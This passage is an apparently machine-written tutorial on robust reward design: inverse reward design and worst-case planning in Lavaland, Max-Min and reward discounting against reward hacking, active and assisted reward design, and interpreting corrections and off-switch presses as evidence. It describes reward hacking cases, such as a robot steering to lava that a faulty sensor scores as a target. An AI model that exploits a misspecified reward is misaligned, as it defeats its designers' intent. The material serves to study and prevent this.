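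In their tests, taking the minimum at each step was substantially more robust than taking it over the whole route, and this choice made more difference than anything else in the planner. They suspect the sampling is the reason. Suppose a shortcut crosses one cell of lava and one of ash, neither of which was on Alice's training map, while a detour crosses two cells of grass at −1 each. The sample contains two candidate rewards. One scores lava at −4 and ash at +3, and the other reverses these scores. The shortcut totals −1 under both, so a robot that takes the minimum over the whole route prefers it to the detour's −2. A robot that takes the minimum at each step scores both lava and ash at −4, for a total of −8, and takes the detour. If Alice dislikes both lava and ash, the detour is the right choice, but the whole-route robot would have needed a single sampled candidate that was harsh on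 both to choose it.

Candidates that penalize every unfamiliar terrain become rare as the number of unfamiliar terrains grows. If there are ten, and each is harmful under half of the candidates independently of the others, only about one candidate in a thousand penalizes all ten. But the per-step version only requires that some candidates in the sample penalize any given terrain, and about half of them will.

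Handling risk at each step can, however, be less cautious than handling it over the whole trajectory. The method in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) considers the worst outcomes for each step's cost, then plans for the average total. The paper notes that this may underestimate the risk of the whole trajectory when costs at different steps are strongly correlated. Doubts about a reward are correlated in this way, since if one lava cell is bad, they probably all are. Taking the minimum reward at each step avoids the problem because it never averages over candidate rewards, and the sum of these minimums cannot be larger than the lowest total under any single candidate.

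### Why the worst case needs a reference point

Adding the same amount to every route's features changes neither the posterior nor the route with the highest mean, but it can change which route has the best worst case. If the robot measures every route relative to the lava shortcut, the shortcut scores 0 under all three candidates. The detour scores −2 under A, +1 under B and −2 under C, so its worst case is −2, and the robot takes the shortcut.

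Hadfield-Menell's explanation is that rewards only mean something relative to each other. For each sampled set of weights, other sets would make the same comparisons between routes but give different absolute scores, so comparing one candidate's 6 with another's 7 makes little sense until they have a common zero. He suggests that perfect inference would remove the difficulty, because the symmetries in the posterior would cancel out. The example casts doubt on this, since it uses the exact posterior and the choice still flips.

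The remedy is to subtract a reference value cᵢ from each candidate's score:

choose ξ to maximise minᵢ (wᵢ · φ(ξ) − cᵢ)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference values.

With the *initial state* as the reference, every candidate reward function gives the robot's starting position a value of zero. When the candidates disagree widely about everything else, the robot tries to stay where it is.

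With the *training feature counts*, cᵢ is the value under candidate i of the average behaviour that Alice's proxy produced on her training map. When uncertain, the robot tries to reproduce that behaviour.

The last option compares each route with *all other trajectories* on the new map. The constant cᵢ is the logarithm of the sum of exp(wᵢ · φ(ξ)) over every trajectory. Subtracting cᵢ makes a route's score the log-probability that a Boltzmann-rational agent with reward weights wᵢ would take it.

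In the example, the robot's route depends on the choice of reference. In the table, staying at the start is assumed to be worth 0 under every candidate. Alice's training route was the dirt route, worth 8, 8 and 6 under A, B and C.

| Reference point | Shortcut, worst case | Detour, worst case | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | 6 | 7 | detour |
| Training feature counts | −2 | −1 | detour |
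| All other trajectories | −1.31 | −2.13 | shortcut |

The last row differs because, by its measure, the detour is riskier. A Boltzmann chooser would take the detour only 12% of the time if lava were harmless, but would still take the shortcut 27% of the time if lava were harmful.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested all six combinations of the two kinds of minimum and the three reference points. Using the training feature counts as the reference point worked best. They attribute this to the similarity between their training and test maps, which meant a robot could usually find a route on the new map much like one from training. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation. They used this comparison to choose a planner for their main experiments, which involved the same kinds of task, so the main results are for the best of six planners.

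### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran their main experiments, published in 2017, in a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass, lava and target cells. They generated random maps in which neighbouring cells tended to match. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. Test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They compared a robot that optimised the proxy literally with robots that used IRD and worst-case planning, one for each of the two approximations to the posterior. They measured the share of runs in which each robot entered lava.

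The task had four versions. In the *side effects* version, the robot had a feature that detected lava, but no lava appeared in training. In the *reward hacking* version, it had two terrain sensors that always agreed in training. On the test map, one sensor registered lava as a target and the other registered it as grass. A literal robot whose proxy relied on the first sensor would drive to the lava to collect its reward. The posterior doesn't settle which sensor to trust, so an IRD robot that plans for the worst case goes to a target on which both agree.

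The two harder versions had no lava detector. The robot instead saw each cell as 50 numbers, drawn at random from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer wanted to score target, dirt and grass as Alice's proxy does, and had forgotten that lava might exist. In the *raw observations* version, a linear regression fitted to 1,000 sampled cells of familiar terrain turned the 50 numbers into a reward. In the *classifier features* version, a classifier labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the label.

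IRD robots entered lava less often than literal ones in the side effects and reward hacking versions. The results for raw observations were much the same, even though the robot had no concept of lava. Rewards that would implicitly penalise lava's unfamiliar readings fitted Alice's proxy as well as the one she wrote, so the worst case steered the robot away. The classifier version was much harder for every robot. A literal robot was fairly likely to find at least one lava cell that the classifier had labelled as a target. The IRD robots had a different difficulty, because they had to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels with a reward that was linear in the raw numbers, and also work out how uncertain that reward was. (The paper and the dissertation show the shares only as bar charts, without printing the values.)

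These results show that the mechanism works, but the measure favors cautious robots. A robot that never moved would enter no lava and get a perfect score, and the results do not include how often the robots reached the target or how much true reward they earned. The experiments also used no rewards written by people, and in the first two versions the proxies were chosen at random.

### Avoiding the pot of gold

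Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to worst-case planning, which is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as a giant pot of gold. Suppose the gold is worth 1,000 under half of the candidate reward functions and nothing under the rest, and fetching it reduces the reward by 0.1. A robot that plans for the worst case will leave the gold alone because it assumes the gold is worth nothing, whereas one that plans with the mean reward will fetch it. Lavaland could not reveal this problem because the only unfamiliar terrain in it was harmful.

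They reply that the robot should ask the designer, and they expected such follow-up questions to be the key to dealing with misspecified objectives. This is a good reply when the robot can wait. Caution makes sense as a temporary measure because the gold will still be there after Alice answers, whereas the robot can't undo driving into lava. The reply is less convincing when nobody is available to answer or the opportunity will soon pass. It also gets harder to apply in richer environments, because almost every real scene contains something the designer never considered, and a robot that stopped to ask about all of it would get little done.

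### Robust optimisation over correlated proxies

Two methods published in 2026 deal with uncertain rewards without computing a posterior over what the designer meant. Max-Min, from *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, starts with a *reference policy*, an existing way of behaving whose results are known to be tolerable. It assumes that the proxy and the true reward have correlation r across the situations the reference policy encounters. It then searches for the policy that does best under the worst reward function consistent with that correlation.

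The solution is easier to follow if both rewards are standardised, so that under the reference policy they have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Any true reward in the set can then be written as

true reward = r × proxy + √(1 − r²) × remainder

where the remainder is uncorrelated with the proxy and otherwise unknown. The worst possible remainder penalises whatever the new policy does more often than the reference policy, beyond what the proxy accounts for. Write G for the new policy's average proxy reward and χ² for a standard measure of how far its pattern of visits to states and actions departs from the reference policy's. The true reward then improves on the reference policy's by at least

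r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

and Max-Min trains a policy to maximise this quantity. For example, with r = 0.6, a policy with G = 2 and χ² = 5 has a guaranteed improvement of 1.2 − 0.8, or 0.4. A policy that pushes the proxy up to G = 3, but with χ² = 34, could do worse than the reference policy by as much as 2.2.

The guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the set and the new policy does only things the reference policy sometimes does. In situations the reference policy never visits, the correlation does not constrain the true reward, and the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. A policy trained this way should therefore avoid lava for much the same reason as an IRD robot. The reference policy also provides a common zero point for comparing rewards, since every reward in the set gives it the same value, as the training feature counts do in Lavaland.

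Max-Min uses one worst-case reward for the whole policy, while the Lavaland planner picks a new one at each step. Rewards in different states are correlated, so they cannot all be as bad as possible at once, which makes Max-Min less conservative than taking a separate worst case for each state. Max-Min does not need to work step by step because it calculates the worst case with a formula, whereas the Lavaland planner has to find it in a sample.

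The paper compares Max-Min with ORPO, an earlier method that optimises the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. The tests covered traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing for diabetes, watering tomatoes in a grid world, and RLHF with a small language model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. In the table, zero is the reference policy's performance and the unit is one standard deviation of reward under that policy. The worst cases exclude situations the reference policy never visited.

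| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, Max-Min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| RLHF | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Max-Min had a better worst case than ORPO in all five tasks, but it is trained to optimise this. On the true reward, it beat ORPO in two tasks and lost in three. This comparison favours ORPO, because its settings were chosen using the true reward, which nobody would have in practice. The pandemic task shows most clearly why robustness matters. Its proxy left out the political cost of restrictions, and ORPO did worse than the reference policy.

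A variant of Max-Min assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It earned more true reward than plain Max-Min in both tasks where it was tested (16.46 in traffic and 3.65 in the pandemic), and a designer can see from the weights of its worst-case reward which features are most exposed to exploitation. But the variant depends on having the right features. In the pandemic task, its worst case among linear rewards fell from 0.65 to −0.17 when the evaluation added political cost to the proxy's features.

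The method's weakness is that it needs a value for r, which is unknown. The paper tests nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 in the traffic task, and only 0.3 and 0.4 produce a policy with higher true reward than the reference policy. It uses the value with the best worst-case return, and suggests starting with a moderate value or estimating r from some examples labelled with the true reward.

### Discounting doubtful rewards

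The other method, from *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the value of an action according to how much disagreement there is about it. The agent keeps five separate estimates of each action's long-run value. It also receives reward ratings from several annotators. Each action then gets the score

μ / (1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ))

where μ is the mean of the five estimates, σₘ is their standard deviation and σₕ is the standard deviation of the annotators' ratings. The experiments used λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5. If an action has a mean value of 10 and both standard deviations are 1, its score is 10/3, or 3.3. An action with a mean of 5 and standard deviations of 0.1 scores 4.2, so the agent prefers it.

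This formula works as intended only when μ is positive. An action with a mean value of −10 and the same large disagreement would score −3.3, so uncertainty would make a bad action look better. Adding a constant to every reward can therefore change which action the agent prefers, as it can in worst-case planning without a reference point. The paper proves that learning with discounted rewards converges, but the proof treats the discount as fixed. In practice, the discount depends on estimates that change as the agent learns.

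The main tests used grid worlds with a goal worth 10 and traps that gave the agent a reward of 4 per visit but counted against it in the true reward. On a ten-by-ten grid, the agent visited traps 274 times in the last 100 episodes, 93.6% fewer than the 4,289.5 visits by DQN, a standard learning algorithm. Three methods designed to make learning more conservative did no better than DQN. The agent's average reward per episode was 1.23, compared with 165.87 for DQN. The agent probably seldom reached the goal, since going straight there would have earned about 8, even after a penalty of 0.1 per step, though the paper presents the low figure as the intended result of avoiding traps. On a six-by-six grid, the agent's true return was −4.0, better than the −19.8 of ordinary Q-learning.

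The small grid also shows which parts of the method matter. Ordinary Q-learning visited the trap about 16 times per episode. Measuring both kinds of disagreement without acting on them reduced visits only to 13.5. Discounting by the annotators' disagreement alone reduced them to 9, discounting by the disagreement among value estimates alone to 4, and using both to about zero. An agent gains very little from measuring its uncertainty if it still optimises the reward without accounting for it, which supports the original objection to planning with the mean.

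However, the annotators were simulated, and one gave ratings five times as noisy on traps as elsewhere, so the disagreement showed the agent where the traps were. Real annotators might agree confidently on a wrong rating. The paper also reports tests on two simulated walking robots. In one of these, standard methods reached returns of about 350, while the discounting agent stayed near 110, about the same as a policy trained separately with a penalty for jerky movement. The paper interprets the higher returns as exploitation of the simulator, though a high return alone does not establish that. Training took two to three times as much computation as with a single value estimate.

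Disagreement among value estimates also reflects a different kind of uncertainty from the one IRD computes. The five estimates differ mainly because the agent has little experience with an action. If Alice's robot kept driving over lava and receiving the zero reward her proxy assigns to it, the estimates would soon converge and the robot would treat lava as harmless. Under IRD, driving over lava doesn't change the posterior over lava weights, because the uncertainty is about what Alice wants, and only more information from her can reduce it.

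## Asking the designer for more information

A robot that plans for the worst case can avoid the lava, but it needs new evidence from Alice to learn whether it had to. She can write a separate reward for each of several maps (*independent reward design*), choose between rewards that the robot offers her (*active IRD*), or revise her reward on a map that the system picked because the reward may fail there (*assisted reward design*). The robot updates its posterior after each answer using the IRD likelihood, as before. The methods differ in how much work Alice must do and in what the robot can learn from her answers.

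### One reward per environment

Designers usually test a reward in several environments and look for one set of weights that works in all of them. This gets frustrating, because a change that corrects the behaviour in one environment often breaks it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan let the designer tune a reward for one environment at a time, without requiring the results to agree. The robot then infers which true rewards would explain all of them. For proxies w̃₁ to w̃ₙ, written for environments M̃₁ to M̃ₙ,

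P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M̃₁) × … × P(w̃ₙ | w, M̃ₙ)

In the running example, the robot used Alice's reward for the map of dirt and grass to assign probabilities of 47% to A (lava harmless), 47% to B (lava harmful) and 6% to C (grass liked). Suppose she now writes a reward for a second map, the one with the lava shortcut and the detour, and this reward sends the robot on the detour. With β = 1, she would do this with probability 0.73 under B but only 0.12 under A or C. Multiplying these by the earlier probabilities and rescaling gives 84% for B, 14% for A and 2% for C.

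Averaging the two sets of weights would be worse, because Alice's first reward gives lava a weight of zero, and an average would treat that zero as her judgment about lava. In the product, the first reward does not change the odds between A and B.

The multiplication assumes that, given the true reward, each proxy depends only on its own environment. This assumption would fail if Alice misunderstood a feature in the same way on several maps, and the robot would then count one mistake several times. The method also assumes that a single reward can work in every environment. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that, for some tasks, each environment has a suitable reward but no single reward suits them all.

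Ratner and colleagues compared independent design with *joint* design, in which a person writes one reward for all the environments at once. In the first study, 30 online participants used sliders to set the reward weights for a robot on five grid maps. Each map showed the route that a hidden true reward would produce, and the participants tried to reproduce that route. The researchers measured regret on 100 new maps. In the second study, 60 people did a similar task with a simulated seven-joint arm moving around a table, a vase and a person. Averaged across the two studies, independent design took 51.4% less time than joint design and led to 69.8% less regret. Participants also rated it easier.

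The comparison changes two things at once, because the robot optimised the joint reward literally but planned with a posterior mean after independent design. Ratner and colleagues therefore also ran IRD on the joint reward, treating it as evidence from every training environment. In the grid world this lowered the regret of joint design, as they expected. Independent design still did significantly better in both studies, so the benefit of writing the rewards separately doesn't come only from the change in how the robot plans.

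### Where the advantage disappears

Three further grid-world experiments, each with 80 participants, varied the maps. Independent design still did better on average, but by a smaller margin than before, taking 25.7% less time and producing 43.6% less regret.

The number of terrains on each map had the clearest effect. Independent design did better when each map contained three or four of the five terrains, and the methods performed about equally when each contained two or all five. With two terrains, the trade-off is trivial under either method. With all five, the designer has to balance every terrain on every map, so dividing the problem does not make it simpler.

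Independent design led to lower regret and was rated easier with three, five, seven or nine maps, but it saved a significant amount of time only with five. Joint design gets harder as maps are added, but each added map also means another tuning job in independent design.

The last experiment varied how many weight settings would reproduce the desired route. When many settings worked, each map was easy to tune, and independent design cut regret significantly. When few worked, each map was hard to tune by itself, and the improvement was smaller and not statistically significant. The harder maps still led to lower regret overall. If few settings give the right route, a designer who finds one is probably close to the true reward, whereas on an easy map many wrong rewards also give the right route.

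Independent design suits a designer who has a handful of manageable environments, each with some of the relevant features. The designer has to fully tune a reward function in each one. This was easier in the experiments than it would be in practice, because participants could see the route they were supposed to produce, while a real designer also has to decide what good behaviour looks like.

### Choosing between rewards

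Each reward that Alice writes gives the robot information about which behaviour she considers best in some environment, but little about how she would rank the rest. That ranking may matter in other environments where the best option is missing. In active IRD, Mindermann and colleagues learn more about the ranking by restricting her options. The robot offers a small set of rewards, called a *query*, and Alice picks the one whose behaviour she likes best. The likelihood then compares her choice only with the other rewards in the query, which also removes most of the planning that full IRD needs to compute its inner constant.

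The earlier flight-booking example shows why a restricted choice can be more informative. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. The table fills in details that fit these preferences and the prices in the example. The total cost of a flight to her is its price plus what she would have paid to avoid its inconveniences.

| Flight | Stops | Overnight | Total cost to Alice |
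|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 1 | yes | $14 |
| $7 | 0 | yes | $10 |
| $8 | 1 | no | $13 |

The $7 flight would still be best even if she didn't mind flying overnight (the totals would be $11, $7 and $13), so her final reward left that preference uncertain.

Now suppose the robot already knows about the $5 and offers Alice two rewards that both ignore stops. With the first, which counts only the price, it would buy the $6 flight. With the second, which also subtracts 3 for an overnight flight, it would buy the $8 one. Neither is the flight she wants, but she prefers the $8 one. Since both have a stop, the likely reason is that avoiding the overnight leg is worth more than $2 to her.

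Mindermann and colleagues choose queries by *expected information gain*:

gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | r)]

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. For answers with probabilities p, it is −Σ p log₂ p, which is zero bits for a certain answer and one bit for a fair coin toss. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what Alice will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew her true reward r, averaged over the current posterior. Subtracting it lowers the score of questions that are unpredictable only because Alice would be guessing, and so favors questions she can answer reliably but whose answers the robot can't predict.

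To apply the formula to the flights, suppose the robot gives equal probability to Alice being willing to pay $3 to avoid an overnight flight and to her not minding overnight flights at all. With β = 1, the formula gives the following results for the three possible comparisons.

| Flights the two rewards would buy | Chance she picks the dearer one if she minds | Chance if she doesn't | Information gain |
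|---|---|---|---|
| $6 and $7 | 98% | 98% | 0 bits |
| $7 and $8 | 5% | 0.2% | 0.02 bits |
| $6 and $8 | 73% | 12% | 0.30 bits |

The most informative query leaves out her favourite. If she picks the $8 flight, the probability that she minds flying overnight rises from 50% to 86%.

Checking every possible query quickly becomes infeasible, because there are about 75 million ways to choose five rewards from a pool of 100. Mindermann and colleagues instead build a query one reward at a time, at each step adding the reward that most increases the expected gain. This takes roughly 500 evaluations, and in their tests it worked as well as searching 10,000 random queries.

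They also propose *feature queries*, in which the robot fixes most of the weights and Alice sets the remaining one or few, for instance with a slider that shows how the behaviour changes. This lets her choose among many rewards at once without inspecting each one. The other weights have to be fixed so that she can judge a particular behaviour instead of stating a trade-off in the abstract.

### Simulated answers

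Mindermann and colleagues tested active IRD on choosing among 100 flights, each described by 20 features, and on a ten-by-ten grid where the agent should approach some objects and avoid others. In most tests, the robot considered a million candidate rewards and asked 20 queries in one training environment, then planned with the posterior mean in 100 new environments. Actively chosen queries led to much lower regret than random queries or full IRD. Their advantage over random queries grew as random queries became less likely to address the remaining uncertainty.

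A separate test compared query sizes, using random queries and only 10,000 candidates so that exact IRD was feasible. Larger sets did better on the first query, since choosing from the full set immediately reveals the best behaviour. After about five queries, small sets did better than full IRD, even though the simulated designer in full IRD chose from the full set again each time. Mindermann and colleagues suggest that a designer might start with a large query and then move to small ones.

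The robot could also learn a complicated true reward from simple questions. In one test, feature queries worked well even though they offered only linear rewards and the true reward included hundreds of interactions between features. When the robot wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, its posterior narrowed but regret stayed high.

A simulated designer answered all of these queries. It chose by the Boltzmann rule with β = 0.5, and the inference used the same rule and β, so the model of the designer was exactly right. Mindermann and colleagues also assumed that a larger query does not make Alice's answers worse, which they call unrealistic. They left user studies to future work.

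*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extended the method by asking the designer to answer each query separately in several environments. In simulations, active IRD with a single environment came close to the best performance after about 50 queries but never fully identified the true reward. One query answered in each of ten environments was enough to identify it. When Liampas asked for one overall answer per batch of environments, the posterior did not converge on any reward, because the reward that does best in one environment may do worst in another. These answers were simulated too, and Liampas warns that people would find it very difficult to judge a reward by its weights.

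*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) supports that warning with a small study. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners saw pairs of reward functions for the hungry-and-thirsty grid, along with an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, and chose which reward in each pair fitted the expert's preferences. From the weights and the ranking alone, they picked the reward that trained the better agent 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than chance. When they also saw a score for how closely each reward's ranking of the trajectories matched the expert's, they were right 93% of the time, or 95% with an added plot.

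The choice resembles an active IRD query, except that the participants did not see the behaviour each reward would produce. Mindermann and colleagues intend Alice to inspect that behaviour, so the 65% does not estimate her accuracy. It does suggest that a query should never show only the weights.

Active IRD is most useful when a designer has a good training environment and wants to know how her preferences extend beyond its best option. She only has to choose or move a slider. But active IRD can't reveal anything about features that are missing from that environment, such as lava.

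### Proposing environments where the reward may fail

Learning about lava requires a map that has some. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, start from the usual trial-and-error process, in which engineers discover such gaps only when they happen on an environment where the reward fails, sometimes after the robot is already in use. He and Dragan's method looks for these environments during development:

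1. The designer writes a reward for the current set of environments.
2. The system updates its posterior, which it stores as 500 sampled candidate rewards.
3. It draws 64 possible new environments at random from a large collection.
4. For each one, it estimates how much the designer's next reward would reduce the entropy of the posterior.
5. It proposes the environment with the largest expected reduction. The designer revises her reward, and the cycle repeats.

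The quantity in step 4 is again information gain, now for an environment instead of a set of rewards. An exact calculation would average over every reward the designer might write next. He and Dragan simplify it by assuming that if a candidate were the true reward, the designer would write exactly that reward. The designer can revise her reward to work in all the environments so far, or write one for the new environment only, as in independent design.

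Given Alice's three candidate rewards, the system would pick the map with the lava shortcut. After her first reward, that map would give 0.30 bits of information, because A and B lead to different routes there. Another map with one dirt route and one grass route would give about 0.17 bits, all of it about whether she likes grass. When plausible rewards lead to different behaviour, there is also a fair chance that whichever one the robot currently follows is wrong. Searching for information therefore tends to turn up failures, although He and Dragan do not search for failures directly and do not guarantee finding them.

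They tested the method on a simplified driving task, in which a car must merge into the leftmost lane among two other cars and two traffic cones. The collection held about 274,000 arrangements of these obstacles. They compared the method with proposing environments at random and with picking the most difficult ones, those with the obstacles closest to the car. With simulated designers, the information-seeking method led to lower regret than either alternative, and its proposals exposed larger errors in the current reward. Some of these proposals were nearly empty roads that would not have ranked as difficult.

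He and Dragan then ran the task with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed rewards according to their own preferences over four rounds with each method. There was no known true reward, so the researchers counted violations of seven rules, such as colliding, leaving the road or speeding. Rewards designed with the information-seeking method caused the fewest violations on average in new environments. Based on the experts' ratings of the car's behaviour, the environments this method proposed were also edge cases more often than those picked for difficulty. In some of the worst-rated cases the car narrowly missed another vehicle without breaking any of the seven rules, so a search based on rule violations would not have found them.

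Assisted reward design suits projects with a good simulator and more environments than anyone could inspect. It requires the most skill from the designer, who has to repair a reward each time. It also takes a lot of computation. With 500 candidates and 64 environments, each proposal requires solving 32,000 planning problems, which took four minutes with a planner that could solve hundreds at once. Many planning problems can't be batched this way.

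The method can discover only problems that arise in its collection of environments, so it would find the lava problem only if someone had put lava in the simulator. Someone who builds a simulator for general use may include hazards that the reward designer forgot, and real driving records may contain hazards that nobody foresaw. If a hazard is missing from all of these, it won't be discovered until the robot encounters it.

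### Later studies with people

Most later human studies ask people to compare trajectories rather than write or choose rewards. For example, Shi and Knox fit reward weights through preference queries, keeping a region of weights free of conflicts and narrowing it to a chosen tolerance. Other researchers choose the environments in which an expert gives demonstrations, as in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). These studies test whether people can answer questions chosen for information gain, but they do not test the IRD model of how people write rewards.

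In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), participants answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by an older criterion, volume removal. They found the information-gain questions easier and preferred the behaviour the robot learned from them. Volume removal sometimes offered two options that people could not tell apart, and the second term of the information-gain formula is designed to avoid such questions.

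*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later test of proposing environments. The system samples candidate rewards from its posterior and works out the best trajectory under each. It then searches for the environment in which a pair of these trajectories would be most informative. In a study, 25 participants each answered six queries per task. The table shows the median correlation between the learned reward and the one participants had been told to follow.

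| Method | Carrying coffee over a table | Delivery route |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random trajectories in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Trajectories from the current average reward | 0.51 | 0.38 |

All the differences from CRED were statistically significant except the one between 0.97 and 0.75. Participants also rated CRED's comparisons as easier than those of random trajectories, with medians of 6 and 4.5 out of 7. This fits a conjecture by Mindermann and colleagues that people understand a trajectory better if it is the best one for *some* reward. As in the studies by Ratner and colleagues, though, participants followed preferences they were given rather than working out their own.

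A system can also tell people what it is unsure about. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a robot that has watched demonstrations in which the teacher attended to some features and neglected others. Their method keeps what the robot learned about the well-taught features, discards its conclusions about the neglected ones, and pushes the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. The robot then chooses questions by their information gain, which focuses them on the neglected features. It can also name those features before each question and ask the person to concentrate on them.

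In a study with 12 participants and ten questions per task, correcting the starting beliefs and naming the neglected feature each improved the learned reward significantly, and doing both improved it by more than the two separate gains combined. The robot received the correct list of neglected features, which a real system would have to infer. Participants reported far less physical effort than a separate group who had given further demonstrations by physically guiding a robot arm (3.8 against 31.7 on a standard workload scale). Their overall workload was also lower (17.4 against 24.2), but that difference was not statistically significant.

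Naming a feature has a drawback. Someone who concentrates on the distance to a person, for example, gives no information about how to weigh it against the distance to a laptop. In simulations with one neglected feature, the learned reward improved over the first few explained questions and then got worse. Some participants noticed the difficulty, and one was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. Merker and colleagues suggest naming more features as the answers come in, but they have not tested when to do so or whether changing the instruction partway would confuse people.

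## Using demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and other cues

Answering a robot's questions takes Alice time, but she also reveals a good deal about what she wants without being asked. For example, she steers the robot away from a flower bed, hits its off switch, or keeps a vase intact for years in a hall she crosses every day. Jeon and colleagues showed that a robot can interpret all of these cues with one formula, and that inverse reward design (IRD) is a special case of it.

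### The general recipe

Jeon and colleagues call their approach *reward-rational choice*. It treats whatever a person does as a choice among options, made by the Boltzmann rule. Applying it requires a *choice set* C and a *grounding function* ψ. The choice set contains the options the person is assumed to have chosen from, whether or not anyone listed them. The grounding function maps each option to agent behaviour, which can be one trajectory or a probability distribution over several. This mapping is needed because a reward function scores trajectories, so it can't score a shove or a sentence directly.

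Let R(c) be the average reward, under a candidate r, of the behaviour that ψ assigns to option c. Then

P(c | r) = exp(β R(c)) / Σ exp(β R(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. Bayes' rule turns this likelihood into a posterior, as before.

In IRD, the options C are the proxy rewards the designer could have written, and the grounding ψ maps each one to the behaviour it produces in the training environment. For linear rewards, R(c) is w · φ̃ and the denominator is the constant Z̃, so the formula becomes the IRD likelihood. Other cues need a different C and ψ.

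| Cue | Options the person chose from | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | the two trajectories on show | the trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | every trajectory the person could have shown | the trajectory itself |
| Redirecting the robot | the robot's planned trajectory and the improved one | the trajectory itself |
| Physical correction | every push the person could have given | the planned trajectory, bent smoothly by the push |
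| Off switch | pressing it or leaving it alone | stopping here for good, or carrying on |
| Instruction in words | every instruction that makes sense for the task | any trajectory that complies, all equally likely |
| Proxy reward | every proxy the designer could have written | what the robot does with it in training |
| Praise or punishment | praise or punishment | what the robot did (praise), or what the person had expected (punishment) |
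| State of the world | every state people could have left behind | any past human trajectory that ends there, all equally likely |

For a comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. To fit a reward model, developers train a network to predict a reward for each step, and add up the predictions to score each trajectory. The difference between two scores gives the probability that a person will prefer the first trajectory. Training adjusts the network to make people's recorded choices more probable. Each comparison raises the preferred trajectory's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability the network had assigned to the opposite choice. If it gave the person's choice a probability of 65%, the adjustment is proportional to 0.35, and at 95% it is proportional to 0.05. Since only the difference between scores matters, no number of comparisons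 can determine the reward's zero point.

The entry for praise and punishment is based on evidence that people judge a robot against their expectations. With β = 1, if Alice expected a route worth 8 and the robot took one worth 7, she would punish it 73% of the time, even though 7 might be a good score. A robot that treated her reaction as a plain numerical reward would conclude that the route was bad.

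The entry for language rules out a kind of malicious compliance, in which a robot told "do not go into the water" obeys by never moving. A person who wanted the robot to stay still could have said so, and the sum over other possible instructions accounts for this.

### What the options have in common

A cue can distinguish two candidate rewards only if they disagree about how much better one option is than another. This is why Alice's proxy revealed nothing about lava, and it applies to every row of the table. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to reach a goal near a rug. Comparing two routes that both reach the goal shows whether the person minds the robot crossing the rug, but reveals nothing about the goal. A demonstration gives information about both, because the person could also have shown routes that never reach the goal. A physical correction gives about as much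 information about the rug as a demonstration does, but none about the goal, because every path the correction could produce still ends there.

The robot knows which options the person chose between in a comparison, but it has to assume what they were in a demonstration or a correction. Jeon and colleagues point out that leaving the options implicit lets the person search a huge set that nobody could show them one by one. They also point out that the robot may be wrong about what was in the set, and will then draw the wrong conclusion.

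### Redirecting the robot

On the map with the lava shortcut, that route is worth 9 to Alice if lava is harmless (A) or she likes grass (C), and 6 if lava is harmful (B). The detour is worth 7 in every case. A robot that plans with the mean reward starts along the shortcut, and Alice steers it onto the detour.

She chose between the same two routes in the previous section, when she wrote a second reward that sent the robot on the detour. The push therefore gives the same evidence, and with β = 1 the posterior again moves from 47% for A, 47% for B and 6% for C to 14% for A, 84% for B and 2% for C. The push is quicker, though, because it takes her a second and she doesn't have to tune a reward.

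The shortcut's mean value falls from 7.59 to 6.47, below the detour's 7, so the robot will now take the detour without another push. It will also be more inclined to avoid lava on other maps, which would not happen if it had treated her push only as a command about this trip.

The result depends on which routes the robot assumes Alice considered. Suppose there is a third route, worth 8 under every candidate, that Alice can't see. If the robot assumes she considered it, her choice of the detour looks more like a mistake, and the probability of B is 71% instead of 84%.

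### Switching the robot off

An off switch appears to give very little information, since Alice either presses it or doesn't. To interpret a press at time t, the robot compares two trajectories. One is the trajectory it had planned. The other is identical up to time t and then stays in the same place until the end. If Alice's true reward is r, she presses the switch with probability

P(off | r) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × (r(planned) − r(stopped)))).

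Both trajectories are identical up to time t, so the reward already collected cancels out. Alice's pressing the switch is therefore evidence about what the robot was about to do. Under this model, leaving the switch alone is also a choice, so a robot that knows Alice is watching can treat her inaction as weak approval.

Suppose stopping is worth 0 under every candidate, and Alice presses the switch just as the robot sets off on the shortcut, instead of redirecting it. The probability that she would do this is about one in 8,100 under A or C, and one in 400 under B, so the posterior for B rises to 95%.

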